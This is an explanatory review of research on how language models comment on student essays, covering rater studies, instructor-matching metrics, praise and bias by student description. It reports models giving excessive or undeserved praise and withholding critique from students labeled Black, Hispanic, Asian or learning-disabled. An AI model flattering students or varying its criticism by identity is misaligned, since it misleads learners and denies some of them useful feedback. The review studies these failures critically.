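The models also differed widely in how often they asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.62 questions per 100 words, while the other three asked between 0.03 and 0.09. If both models' comments were about as long as the average for all four, Claude asked roughly one question every two comments, more than the instructors did, and GPT-5.2 asked about one every 23. All four models received the same prompt, which called for "revision and reflection" but didn't mention questions, and they seem to have interpreted it very differently.

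The difference in first-person pronouns remains when the unit changes. Instructors used about one every two comments, and the models about one every 38. A comment such as "I was still thinking about the noise when you got to exercise" describes the reader's own reaction. The models mostly wrote about the essay without referring to themselves.

### Expert ratings of 105 comments

Two other college English instructors rated 44 instructor comments and 61 model comments on five of the essays. They worked separately and didn't know who had written each comment. The table shows their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for the 85 comments attached to sentences.

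| Dimension | What the raters considered | Instructors | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Does it name the exact issue and explain why it is a problem? | 1.96 | 3.80 | +1.85 |
| Actionability | Would the student know what to change? | 2.21 | 3.61 | +1.40 |
| Content accuracy | Is the comment correct? | 3.71 | 4.35 | +0.65 |
| Clarity | Would a high school student understand it? | 2.85 | 3.42 | +0.57 |
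| Relevance | Does it stay on the assigned goal? | 3.93 | 4.35 | +0.43 |
| Location accuracy | Does it highlight the right text and no more? | 4.19 | 4.38 | +0.19 |
| Tone | How negative or positive is it? | 3.35 | 3.17 | −0.19 |

The models also scored higher on the global comments, except on tone, where instructors scored 0.75 higher. Tone doesn't quite measure quality, since a 3 means neutral and a neutral comment can be good. But students may care about the difference, especially if every comment contains criticism.

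Surprisingly, the raters gave higher clarity scores to comments written at a college reading level, even though they had instructions to mark down wordy feedback and words a high school student might not know. They may have found fuller explanations easier to follow, or overestimated what high school students find clear. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality (2026)*, which covered writing in computer science courses, students preferred a small language model's feedback to a larger model's and a human's, and rated it more readable than either. This is a reason to ask students directly about clarity.

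The two FOXGLOVE raters agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.36 for sentence comments and 0.35 for global comments. The coders in the 2024 study reached 0.71 to 0.84, but they had practiced together and refined their codebook until they agreed. The FOXGLOVE raters practiced on one essay, so their scores may better reflect how much instructors normally differ about good feedback. But with only two raters and five essays, another pair could produce noticeably different gaps.

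### How much of the gap comes from length

The raters often explained a high score by calling the feedback more comprehensive. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the models' comments scored higher because they were longer. For each dimension, they fitted a straight line predicting a comment's rating from its word count alone. A comment thirty words longer tended to score about one point higher for specificity. Length accounted for 75% of the variation in specificity ratings and 54% in actionability ratings, although the raters' guidelines said that neither score should depend on length.

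The researchers then measured how far each group's ratings were, on average, from what the line predicted. On this measure, the models' advantage in specificity fell from 1.85 points to 0.45, and in actionability from 1.40 to 0.42. The researchers concluded that length explained a substantial part of the gap.

The direction is plausible, but this method probably removes too much. The line was fitted to all the comments regardless of who wrote them, so it can attribute to length the effect of other things that the models did better.

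For example, suppose raters give a 2 to two instructor comments of 30 and 50 words, and a 4 to two model comments of 70 and 90 words. Length makes no difference within either group, but a line fitted through all four points rises by 0.04 per word because the model comments are both longer and rated higher. The model comments are 40 words longer on average, so using this line to adjust for length removes 1.6 points of the two-point gap between the groups and leaves only 0.4.

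*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns against this procedure because it can make a significance test too conservative and bias the estimated difference. The usual solution is to put length and source in the same regression, which estimates the effect of length by comparing comments from the same kind of writer. In the example, this would correctly leave the whole two-point gap.

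Doing this exactly would require the ratings of individual comments, but the published averages, standard deviations and slopes allow a rough estimate. They imply that about 54% of the variation in comment length is between instructors and models. If so, FOXGLOVE's method keeps only about 46% (1 − 0.54) of the gap that a regression with both variables would find.

| Dimension | Original gap | Published gap after adjustment | Estimated gap with length and source together |
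|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +1.85 | +0.45 | +1.0 |
| Actionability | +1.40 | +0.42 | +0.9 |
| Content accuracy | +0.65 | +0.24 | +0.5 |
| Clarity | +0.57 | +0.12 | +0.3 |
| Relevance | +0.43 | +0.17 | +0.4 |
| Location accuracy | +0.19 | +0.06 | +0.1 |
| Tone | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.1 |

By these estimates, length explains a little under half of the models' advantage in specificity, about a third in actionability and a fifth in content accuracy. The estimates assume that an extra word has the same effect for instructors and models. They also depend heavily on comments of around 60 words, where the two groups overlap, and there can't be many of those in a sample of 85.

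Neither adjustment shows whether length deserved the credit it got. Here are two invented comments on the skate park essay, each 25 words long:

- "The neighbors object to noise, but your reply is about exercise. A reader who worries about noise still has no reason to change her mind."
- "A strong rebuttal is an important part of any persuasive essay. Consider developing yours more fully so that your argument becomes more convincing to readers."

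The first comment explains the problem, which the specificity score was supposed to reward, while the second is padding. A correction for word count treats them the same, so it can remove the credit for a useful explanation along with any bias toward long comments.

The effect of length also depends on what the raters score. In the 2024 study, the coders gave all of ChatGPT's feedback on an essay a single accuracy score. Steiss and colleagues thought its longer feedback might have lost points because it had more room for mistakes and "fluff." FOXGLOVE's raters scored each comment separately, so a model that left too many comments didn't lose points for overwhelming the student. Chen and colleagues found that longer feedback on programming answers tended to get higher human ratings, but the correlation (0.498) was not statistically significant (p = 0.143).

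An experiment could separate the effects of length and content. Editors could cut each model comment to about 40 words while keeping its main point, and new raters could score either the original or the short version. If the short versions scored nearly as well, the extra words would be wasting students' time. If the scores fell sharply, the researchers could check whether the editors had removed explanations or only made the comments look less thorough.

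### Whether the raters recognized the models

In the 2024 study, the coders weren't told whether a human or ChatGPT wrote the feedback, but they could usually tell. According to The Hechinger Report, they recognized ChatGPT by its language and tone, and the humans by their comments in the margins. Steiss and colleagues doubted that this had biased the scores but couldn't rule it out.

FOXGLOVE removed the difference in format, since both groups attached comments to sentences, but the difference in style remained. If comment lengths in each group roughly followed a bell curve, someone who guessed "model" for every comment over 60 words would be right about 85% of the time. The raters saw feedback from two instructors and two models on each essay, which made the styles easy to compare. Liu and colleagues report no test of whether the raters guessed the source, so it isn't clear how blind they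 were. Recognizing the source could have raised or lowered the ratings, depending on what the raters thought of AI.

Model feedback can be harder to identify when the model imitates a particular teacher. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Llama 3 was given ten examples of a teacher's feedback and then wrote feedback on student essays. Of the 22 students who guessed whether their feedback came from the teacher or the model, 13 were right, which is not clearly better than chance. Those students saw only one kind of feedback, so they had less evidence for their guesses than the FOXGLOVE raters had. Researchers repeating FOXGLOVE could give the models examples of instructors' comments, match the lengths of the model and instructor comments, and ask the raters to guess the source after they finish scoring.

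## SEFORA: whether models raise the issues an instructor raised

FOXGLOVE's raters had to decide for themselves what makes a comment good. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues avoided this by collecting comments that instructors had written to their own students and measuring how closely models' comments matched them. In their 2026 results, the best score on the full set of paragraphs was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models mostly raised different points from the instructors. This doesn't show that the models' comments were bad, because nobody knows how closely a second instructor's comments would have matched the first's.

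### Comments from real courses

SEFORA contains 371 essays by 155 college students, mostly from first-year English courses in composition, fiction and English as a second language. Some students handed in two or three versions of an essay, for a total of 564 drafts. The instructors left 5,684 inline annotations, about ten per draft, and wrote overall comments on 437 drafts. Some highlights are color-coded, with pink for an especially good line, yellow for a problem and green for an idea to expand in the next draft.

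Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues call the instructors' feedback "overwhelmingly facilitative" and say the instructors often ask the writer open questions. They don't give a count, so "overwhelmingly" could mean 70% or 95%.

These comments are more realistic than FOXGLOVE's, because FOXGLOVE's instructors commented on strangers' essays. But they may be more thorough than usual, because the researchers offered each instructor an extra $100 a term for detailed feedback on every participating student's work.

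### How UniMatch scores a comment

The scoring method, UniMatch, first splits the instructor's and the model's comments on a paragraph into feedback units. A feedback unit is a self-contained statement about one aspect of the student's writing. For example, "This is well-written, but try to make it more concise" contains one unit of praise and one of criticism. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, does the splitting.

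Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then compares every instructor unit with every model unit and scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 4. The example pairs come from the guideline in its prompt.

| Score | Meaning | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nearly equivalent as feedback | "Great job!" / "Wow, this paragraph is really well-written!" |
| 3 | Same point, but a detail differs | "Add more details about the scene." / "What did he see exactly?" |
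| 2 | One important point in common, another different | "Very nice voice and tone." / "Very well-developed characters!" |
| 1 | Only a minor similarity, such as both being praise | "Interesting conversation between you and Sara!" / "Nice job with the sensory details." |
| 0 | Unrelated or contradictory | "This paragraph is great!" / "This paragraph is a little choppy" |

The score depends little on how directive a comment is. An instruction to add details paired with a question about what the character saw scores 3, and the guideline gives a 4 to "Too many repeated words" paired with "Try to broaden the vocabulary used." A model could therefore score very well against a facilitative instructor while telling students what to do. The difference between a 1 and a 2 is also slight, since the example pair for each consists of compliments about different things.

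An algorithm then pairs up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible, using each unit at most once. If *S* is the total similarity of the chosen pairs, then:

precision = *S* / (4 × number of model units)

recall = *S* / (4 × number of instructor units)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how much of the model's feedback corresponds to something the instructor wrote. Recall is how much of the instructor's feedback the model's feedback covers. F1 combines the two into one number that is closer to the lower of them. The highest score a pair can get is 4.

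Take the ninth grader's paragraph about starting school at 9:00. Suppose the instructor writes, "Your brother's bedtime is a smart detail, but how does more sleep turn into better grades?" This is two units. A model writes three, and the similarity scores might look like this:

| | "You state your position clearly." | "Explain your reasoning in more depth." | "Which studies do you mean?" |
|---|---|---|---|
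| "Your brother's bedtime is a smart detail" | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| "How does more sleep turn into better grades?" | 0 | **3** | 1 |

The best matching links the two compliments for 1 point and the two comments about reasoning for 3 points. The total is 4, so precision is 4/12 = 0.33, recall is 4/8 = 0.50 and F1 is 0.40.

The question about the studies is unmatched. It is probably the model's most useful comment, because the student wrote only "Studies prove," but deleting it would raise precision to 4/8 and F1 to 0.50. "Explain your reasoning in more depth" scores three out of four points, though it would fit almost any essay.

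### The human checks

Two graduate students split more than 50 pieces of feedback into units by hand. Their boundaries agreed with an F1 of 0.96, and GPT-5-nano's boundaries matched the version they settled on with an F1 of 0.97. Similarity was harder to judge. The students' scores for 120 pairs correlated at 0.76, and Gemini's scores correlated at 0.81 with the students' average. Simpler measures did worse, with counts of shared words barely correlating with the human scores. The best method based on embeddings reached 0.67. Embeddings represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers.

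To test the whole method, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues picked 20 paragraphs, each with three pieces of model feedback whose UniMatch F1 scores were near 0, 0.5 and 1. A writing expert ranked the three, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with F1. The correlation would be about this high if the expert's ranking matched the F1 order on two-thirds of the paragraphs and had one neighboring pair swapped on the rest.

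However, the expert ranked the feedback by its quality "against the reference feedback," meaning the instructor's comments, which is much the same comparison that UniMatch makes automatically. The result is good evidence that UniMatch measures closeness to the instructor's comments, but it doesn't show that closer feedback is better. The test was also fairly easy, because the three pieces of feedback differed so much.

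### What the models scored

The researchers tested five models with different prompts, 74 configurations in total. The models commented only on the 3,499 paragraphs that an instructor had annotated, and they usually saw the rest of the essay too. In the base setting, the researchers gave each model the assignment, its rubric and a list of feedback categories such as elaboration, mistakes and praise, and asked for the single most important comment. The last column gives the results when the prompt didn't limit the number of comments.

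| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.277 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.374 | 0.268 | 0.312 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.376 | 0.273 | 0.316 | 0.136 |

The highest F1 in any of the 74 configurations was 0.391, measured only on paragraphs with exactly one instructor annotation. On all annotated paragraphs, the highest was 0.317, from Qwen2.5 72B with five example comments in its prompt.

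Of the 74 configurations, 56 used small open models with seven or eight billion parameters and only nine used GPT-5.1, so the test was narrower than the total suggests. Stronger models have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't show how well a current model would match an instructor.

It is also hard to tell what these scores mean for a student. GPT-5.1's precision of 0.376 means its units earned an average of 1.5 points out of 4. That could happen if about 38% of them matched the instructor's almost exactly and the rest had nothing in common with them, or if nearly all were loosely related. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues describe a version of UniMatch that counts a pair only if its similarity reaches a chosen level, which could distinguish these cases. They report that it ranks the 74 configurations in the same order, but they don't publish its scores.

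### How the number of comments affects the score

The number of comments had the largest effect on the scores. Asking for one comment instead of setting no limit raised F1 in 27 of 28 matched comparisons, by an average of 0.090. GPT-5.1 had the largest increase, from 0.136 to 0.316, but its results varied a lot with the rest of the prompt. The units per paragraph are calculated from the published totals.

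| What the prompt included | F1 with no limit | F1 with one comment | Units per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.253 | 0.296 | 1.9 → 1.1 |
| Rubric and categories | 0.136 | 0.316 | 5.1 → 1.1 |
| Rubric and examples | 0.305 | 0.302 | 1.6 → 1.1 |
| Rubric, categories and examples | 0.285 | 0.307 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

In the setting with the large increase, GPT-5.1 wrote about five units per paragraph before examples were added. The prompt listed six kinds of feedback, and the model may have treated them as a checklist. Adding five examples of instructors' comments reduced the average to 1.2 units without an explicit limit. The no-limit prompt still gave guidance on quantity, since it specified a few sentences, "each addressing a specific improvement or commendation."

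GPT-5.1 recovered slightly more of what the instructors had raised when it wrote more. Its recall was 0.273 with one comment and 0.294 with no limit. But without the limit it wrote 17,739 units instead of 3,892, and its precision fell from 0.376 to 0.089.

Some of this drop comes from the formula itself. The published figures imply that instructors wrote about 1.5 units per annotated paragraph, so if a model writes five, three or four of them usually can't be matched, however good they are. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that too much feedback overwhelms students. They are probably right about GPT-5.1, which wrote 17,739 units, or about 31 per draft, compared with nine or ten from the instructors. But UniMatch also penalizes a useful second comment on a paragraph where the instructor left only one.

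Limiting the model to one comment also limits recall, because one comment can't cover 1.5 units. Even if every comment matched something the instructor wrote, recall could reach only about 0.65 and F1 about 0.79.

A real tool would also have to choose which paragraphs to comment on, and the test doesn't measure this. Instructors annotated only 43% of the paragraphs in SEFORA, and the test asked models to comment only on those. If GPT-5.1 had commented on every paragraph at the same rate as in the base setting, its F1 would have fallen from 0.316 to about 0.20.

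The other changes to the prompt mattered less:

- **Feedback categories** raised F1 by about 0.035 when the prompt included a rubric and 0.059 when it didn't. The list may have helped partly by reminding models that praise was an option.
- **Examples** raised F1 by 0.017 on average, with most of the gain coming when the prompt set no limit on comments.
- **Rubrics** made little consistent difference. The researchers suggest that a rubric mainly helps to show whether a draft is on task, while these instructors commented on how well the student had carried the task out.
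- **Step-by-step reasoning**, which they tried only on the three small models with no limit on comments, raised F1 by 0.041. Asking for a single comment worked better.

### When a fair comment doesn't match

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) uses part of SEFORA to compare what teachers and models focus on. In one paragraph, a student lists the musicals, shows and books that the student and a twin have been obsessed with. The instructor liked the details but asked how they developed a central idea, and then, "who is your audience for this essay?" Google's Gemini 2 Flash wrote that the paragraph felt repetitive because several sentences in a row started with "I love," which is a fair comment but probably wouldn't match the instructor's.

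Gemini was right about the repetition, since "I love" appears in each of the first three sentences. UniMatch would probably still give Gemini's comment a 0 or a 1. The instructor's questions matter more to the essay, so it would be reasonable to mark the comment down for its priorities but not for its accuracy. F1 can't show which of the two caused a low score.

The instructor's comment also begins with "Again, great details," so the instructor had evidently praised this student's details before. The models in the UniMatch experiments received the essay but not the instructor's other comments or any information about what the class had been working on that week. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing information rather than poor judgment. Giving a model the instructor's earlier comments to the same student would be an easy way to test this.

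Instructors can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* checked teachers' comments for accuracy by the same criteria as models' comments and kept only those that passed. SEFORA has no such filter, so if an instructor misread a paragraph, a model would lose points for reading it correctly.

Generic praise, however, can score well. In SEFORA's composition classes, Almousa and colleagues classified 84.9% of the instructor's comments on final drafts as praise. Suppose a program wrote "Great job!" next to each paragraph the instructor commented on, without reading any of them. If each instructor comment counts as one unit and the compliments match the instructor's praise with an average similarity of 2, the program's F1 would be 0.42. With an average of 3, it would be 0.64. The scores would be lower on early drafts, where the instructor praised much less. But since generic praise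 can earn any credit under UniMatch, the results should include a baseline that comments without reading the essay.

Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly assess whether feedback is helpful, appropriate or actionable. Yet they justify using instructors as the standard partly by saying that LLM feedback on open-ended writing "remains far from human quality." The two papers they cite for this, from 2023 and 2024, study models' creative writing rather than their feedback. FOXGLOVE's raters, who judged the comments directly, scored the models' comments higher than the instructors' on most dimensions.

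### What another instructor would have scored

The most important missing number is the F1 of one instructor's comments scored against another's, which Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues don't report.

Researchers in automatic grammar correction had the same problem. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* (2015), Bryant and Ng had ten people correct the same 50 student essays. One person made 5,560 edits and another made 2,391. On one sample sentence, no two people made exactly the same corrections. When people were scored against each other, none exceeded 75% on F0.5, a version of F1 that weights precision more heavily. One leading system's score ranged from 23.67% to 30.70%, depending on whose corrections served as the reference. Bryant and Ng therefore proposed reporting a system's score as a ratio to the human score.

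Correcting grammar is a much narrower task than commenting on an essay. A sentence has a limited number of reasonable corrections, while an instructor could comment on a paragraph's evidence, tone, opening or place in the argument. Two instructors commenting on the same essay would probably agree less than two people correcting the same sentence.

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, found that a trained human can score very low on a task closer to feedback. They used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, each rated on ten aspects such as accuracy and logic. The task was to identify the aspects that were unusually weak compared with the rest of the essay, according to the combined ratings of 12 people. A single rater from the 12 averaged 31.35 out of 100 on F0.5, and GPT-4.1 averaged 33.71. Labeling every aspect a weakness would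 score about 12. The human should have had an advantage, because the combined ratings included each rater's own scores.

GPT-4.1 did slightly better than a trained rater at picking weak aspects from a list, though its score alone might make it look bad at finding weaknesses. These numbers aren't directly comparable with UniMatch's, because picking aspects from a list is a different task from writing comments.

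Experts who write free-form critiques don't agree much either. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), pairs of reviews of the same paper for the machine learning conference ICLR overlapped by only 10.8% in 2026, among reviews that a detector didn't flag as LLM text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that GPT-4's comments on research papers overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' did with each other. In FOXGLOVE, Liu and colleagues found a similar result for where comments are placed in student essays.

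For these reasons, the highest realistic UniMatch score is probably well below 1, but that doesn't mean the models have reached it. GPT-5.1 would be at 90% of the human level if a second instructor scored 0.35, but at 45% if that instructor scored 0.70. The second result would much more strongly support the claim that models miss what instructors prioritize. The 2024 comparison with ChatGPT offers some independent support for that claim, at least for older models, because the educators' biggest advantage was in choosing what the student should work on next.

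A few hundred paragraphs would probably be enough for a useful estimate. A second instructor could comment on them with the same materials the models had, and UniMatch could score those comments against the original instructor's. Someone who had taught the same course could then comment with access to the class materials and the student's earlier drafts, which would show how much the extra context helps.

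SEFORA's instructors could also label each of the models' unmatched comments on their own students' essays as wrong, right but not worth mentioning, or worth mentioning. F1 penalizes all three kinds equally, but only the wrong comments would mislead a student.

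## Praise: how much models give, to whom, and how specific it is

In one college composition course, 36% of the teacher's comments on paragraphs contained only praise. Six models commented on the same paragraphs, and only one or two of their 5,004 comments did. In another study, seven models praised all 35 student projects they assessed. Most of this difference comes from what the researchers asked the models to write. A third study found that models praise and criticize the same essay differently depending on its supposed author, a problem that neither total would show.

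### What praise does

Psychologists sort praise by what it evaluates. Person praise is about the student ("You're a really engaging writer"), process praise is about how the student worked, and outcome praise is about the result. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research linking person praise to self-worth that depends on success, and process praise to greater persistence. Hattie and Timperley write that praise often draws students' attention away from the task.

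Praise also has to seem deserved. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026) repeats an earlier warning that praise may motivate students but "if used indiscriminately it can appear insincere." A student who gets "Great work!" on every draft also can't tell which draft was better.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), which concerns the praise that human tutors give, recommends praise that is truthful, prompt, specific and tied to effort instead of ability. Effort is hard to praise in written feedback because a draft doesn't show it, so a comment like "You worked hard on this" is a guess. A reader with only one draft can get about as close to process praise as possible by describing a decision visible in the text, such as "You dealt with the objection before moving on."

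### Four tests

Praise should pass four tests: the strength is real, the comment names it, the comment explains its effect, and the praise is due at this point. The invented comments below are about the ninth grader's paragraph on starting school at 9:00. The student mentions a brother who goes to bed at ten but still falls asleep on the bus, and writes, "Studies prove teenagers need more sleep."

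| Comment | Real? | Named? | Effect explained? | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great work! You're a really engaging writer." | Can't tell | No | No | Can't tell |
| "The studies you cite make your argument easy to trust." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I like the detail about your brother's bedtime." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Telling us your brother is in bed by ten answers the reader who thinks tired students just stay up too late." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
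| "You ended every sentence with a period, so I always knew where to stop." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The compliment about studies could stop the student from fixing a real weakness, because she doesn't cite any. The short remark about the bedtime tells her what to keep, but the longer one also explains why it works, so she could answer a different objection the same way in her next essay. The compliment about periods is accurate and complete, and it might please a seven-year-old, but a ninth grader would probably find it insulting.

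Models can give praise that isn't due. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes feedback on statistics exams that included "Good work" even when the student's answer was wrong. The Writor audit didn't assess whether praise explained its effect or was due.

Coders can check the first three qualities from the essay and the comment alone. To judge whether praise is due, they also need to know the student's age, what she did in earlier drafts and what else the reader has told her.

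### Measuring whether praise is due

Vennemeyer and colleagues tried to measure this fourth quality in short conversations, none of them about student essays. They estimated how much praise a user's statement warranted from its quality and from how well that kind of user should do. They then calculated:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

"Praise given" is the sum of the strengths of all praising sentences, each scored from 0 to 1. A correct answer to an easy arithmetic problem warrants more praise for a five-year-old than for an engineer.

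All four models tested gave much more excess praise in subjects where quality is a matter of judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its responses about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. Arguing a position in an essay is more like moral reasoning than like chemistry, so these results give reason to expect excess praise in essay feedback too. The models most often overpraised insight, describing ordinary remarks as unusually nuanced or original.

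Adding "What do you think?" to the same statements raised the share of responses with excess praise from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B. Students ask much the same question when they request feedback.

The models' praise also varied little with how much users had earned. Between the tenth of conversations that warranted the least praise and the tenth that warranted the most, the amount estimated to be warranted rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but GPT-5.4's praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. A target of 8.12 isn't believable, since a reply would need more than eight sentences of the strongest possible praise to reach it. The result at the low end is more convincing, because GPT-5.4 gave noticeable praise where almost none was due.

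People only partly agree about when praise is excessive. Two educators, each with more than 30 years in classrooms, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58 and with the researchers at an average kappa of 0.45.

The formula also ignores missing praise. If a student earned a compliment and didn't get one, the difference is negative and the formula turns it into zero, so a model that never praised anyone would get a perfect score.

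### One teacher and six models

Almousa and colleagues found models that almost never praised. Their collection FEEDTYPE, released in September 2026, has 1,966 paragraphs from SEFORA's composition, fiction and English as a second language courses, each with exactly one teacher comment. They had six models write one comment on each paragraph: Mistral 7B, Mistral 24B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 70B, Gemini 2 Flash and LearnLM, which Google trained for education.

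A Gemini model then sorted every comment into seven categories: task constraints, concepts, elaboration, clarification, mistakes, praise and other. Its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.78. The table shows how many comments in the composition course were praise when the models got the basic prompt. The teacher's counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Draft | Teacher | Highest of the six models | Gemini 2 Flash |
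|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26.9% (130 of 484) | 0.2% | 0% |
| Revision | 38.1% (91 of 239) | 0% | 0% |
| Final | 84.9% (79 of 93) | 0% | 0% |

The teacher's counts total 816 comments, but the course has 834 paragraphs. The percentages seem to leave out 18 comments labeled "other." Including them would lower the final-draft figure to about 80% and the other two by a point or less.

The teacher's pattern makes sense because a student can still act on a critique of a first draft, but usually won't revise the final draft again. The models had information about which draft they were commenting on, but their praise didn't increase from the first draft to the final one.

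The teacher gave more praise than the models, but it wasn't necessarily good praise. Almousa and colleagues' example from a final draft is the single word "Nice," next to a passage about writing with a grandfather's pen. The student learns that the passage works, but not why.

Two other prompts listed the seven categories with their definitions, and one of them also included examples. With these prompts, Mistral 24B produced some praise, which it had never done with the basic prompt. Gemini 2 Flash still produced none, even though praise was one of the listed categories.

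The researchers' coverage measure counts a category as covered if a model uses it even once, so a single compliment in 1,966 comments is enough for praise to count. LearnLM got full coverage with the basic prompt, even though none of its comments in the composition course was praise.

### Praise for stronger students

The composition teacher also praised stronger students more often. Almousa and colleagues split students at the median grade for each essay and draft. Praise made up 209 of the 499 comments to the stronger group (41.9%) and 91 of the 335 to the weaker group (27.2%). Draft stage explains little of this gap, since final drafts made up similar shares of the two groups' essays (16% for the stronger group and 14% for the weaker). No model showed a similar difference, because none gave enough praise for the amount to vary between groups.

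The size of the gap is uncertain. In a check on about 400 comments, praise was 40.5% for stronger students and 24.7% for weaker ones by Gemini's labels, but 30.9% and 24.6% by human labels, a gap less than half as large. The significance test also treated the 834 comments as independent, although they came from one teacher and about 30 students. The same teacher assigned the grades, so a good opinion of an essay could have raised both its grade and the amount of praise.

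A model should not necessarily copy this pattern. Stronger essays have more to praise, but the excess-praise formula implies that a weak writer who does better than expected has earned praise too. A teacher who has read a student's earlier work can recognize that progress. The models in this experiment received the teacher's previous comments but not the previous draft, so they couldn't compare the drafts to identify what the student had changed.

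### Why the models gave so little praise

The models' prompt probably accounts for much of the result, since it contained instructions that the teacher did not have. Each model had to find the "SINGLE most important feedback focus" in the paragraph and write "ONE short constructive feedback comment," without listing strengths and weaknesses. A model that takes "constructive" to mean suggesting an improvement will never write a comment that only praises.

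The coding rule also leaves some praise uncounted, because a comment that contains praise and anything else goes into the other category. Almousa and colleagues print four model comments on a paragraph comparing overthinking to a lamp that uses too much energy, and three of them open with a compliment. Gemini's comment calls the comparison "an interesting connection" and then asks for a specific example, so it counts as elaboration. The teacher's comment also opens with a compliment and counts as elaboration.

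The models wrote almost no comments consisting only of praise. The teacher wrote many more under the same coding rule, so the difference is real, but nobody has counted the compliments inside the models' critiques.

A student can take praise on its own as a sign to leave something unchanged, but may read a compliment followed by a suggestion as only a polite opening. Mistral 24B's comment, for example, says the student used repetition effectively and then suggests varying the sentence structure, which could remove the repetition.

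The study has other limits. The comparisons by draft and by grade come from one teacher's composition classes and include only 23 final essays. Almousa and colleagues excluded any paragraph with more than one comment, which would remove cases where the teacher praised and critiqued the same paragraph in separate comments. The models are small or old, and the Gemini version is uncertain because the paper names Gemini 2 Flash but cites Google's page for Gemini 3 Flash.

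### The same essay with a different description

Praise can also depend on how the student is described to the model. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan and colleagues, March 2026), which found more corrections for students labeled English learners, also tested labels for race, gender, disability, achievement and motivation. Half of the 600 essays were about requiring community service, and half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is natural. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, commented on each essay once with no description of the student and once with each of 12 descriptions, such as "The student is Black / African American."

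For race, the researchers compared word frequencies in the feedback with those under the label "White." For English learners and students with a learning disability, they used feedback written without a student description as the baseline. They then took the 20 or so words most strongly associated with each description and measured what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out function words and words about the essay topic.

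| Description | Some words that became more common | Some that became less common | List's share with no description | Change with the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | powerful, excellent, great, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, good | 1.0% | +1.9 points (+180%) |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, polished | evidence, claim, argument, reasoning | 1.7% | +2.0 points (+118%) |
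| Asian | culture, respect, academic, great | evidence, claim, vague, unclear | 2.4% | +1.4 points (+59%) |
| English language learner | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument | 4.9% | +3.8 points (+78%) |
| Learning disability | great, try, let's, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument, specific | 3.3% | +3.3 points (+102%) |

These numbers measure word use. The 180% increase for Black students doesn't mean they got 180% more praise, because only about four of the words on that list are compliments. "Powerful" and "excellent" became more common, and "good" less common. Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. The words and sample comments fit that conclusion, but they didn't count instances of praise or criticism.

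The evidence that models withheld critique is more consistent. The word "evidence" appeared less often in feedback to students with any of these three racial labels and to English learners, and words for reasoning or argument appeared less often in feedback to students with a learning disability. A reader needs these words to question whether an argument works. The models more often told students labeled "White" to support their claims with specific evidence.

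The list for English learners contains no clear compliments, so there is no sign that extra praise came with the extra correction. For students with a learning disability, the tone was friendlier but the expectations seemed lower. The Learning Agency calls this "patronizing warmth." The feedback used words like "we" and "let's" alongside advice to make the writing shorter and easier.

The effect sizes are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose words that were more common with a description and then measured the increase in the same feedback. Some of those words would have been more common by chance. Choosing the words from feedback on half the essays and measuring them in feedback on the other half would avoid this. The word lists for identity labels also depended on the assignment. Only 24–38% of the top words overlapped between the two topics, though some of the others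 were near-synonyms.

The basic finding is still credible because the prompts differed only in the description of the student. It is less clear how often this happens in classrooms. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the prompts used names associated with different groups instead of explicit labels. But a feedback tool connected to school records might receive a student's language or disability status without the teacher typing it in.

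Human teachers do this too. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students' work or held back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Models trained on human writing could have learned the same habit.

### Why rating comments one at a time misses this

GPT-4o wrote "Your personal story is powerful!" to a student described as Black. If the story is good, a rater could reasonably approve that comment. The comment is a problem only if the same essay would have received a question about its evidence had the student been described differently. The rater never sees the feedback for that version.

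Suppose a model leaves four accurate, specific comments on every essay. With one label, it gives three critiques and one item of praise, and with another, one critique and three items of praise. A rater who scores each comment separately will pass all of them and can't mark down a critique that was never written. Feedback for both labels therefore scores 100%, although one version gives the student three times as much to work on.

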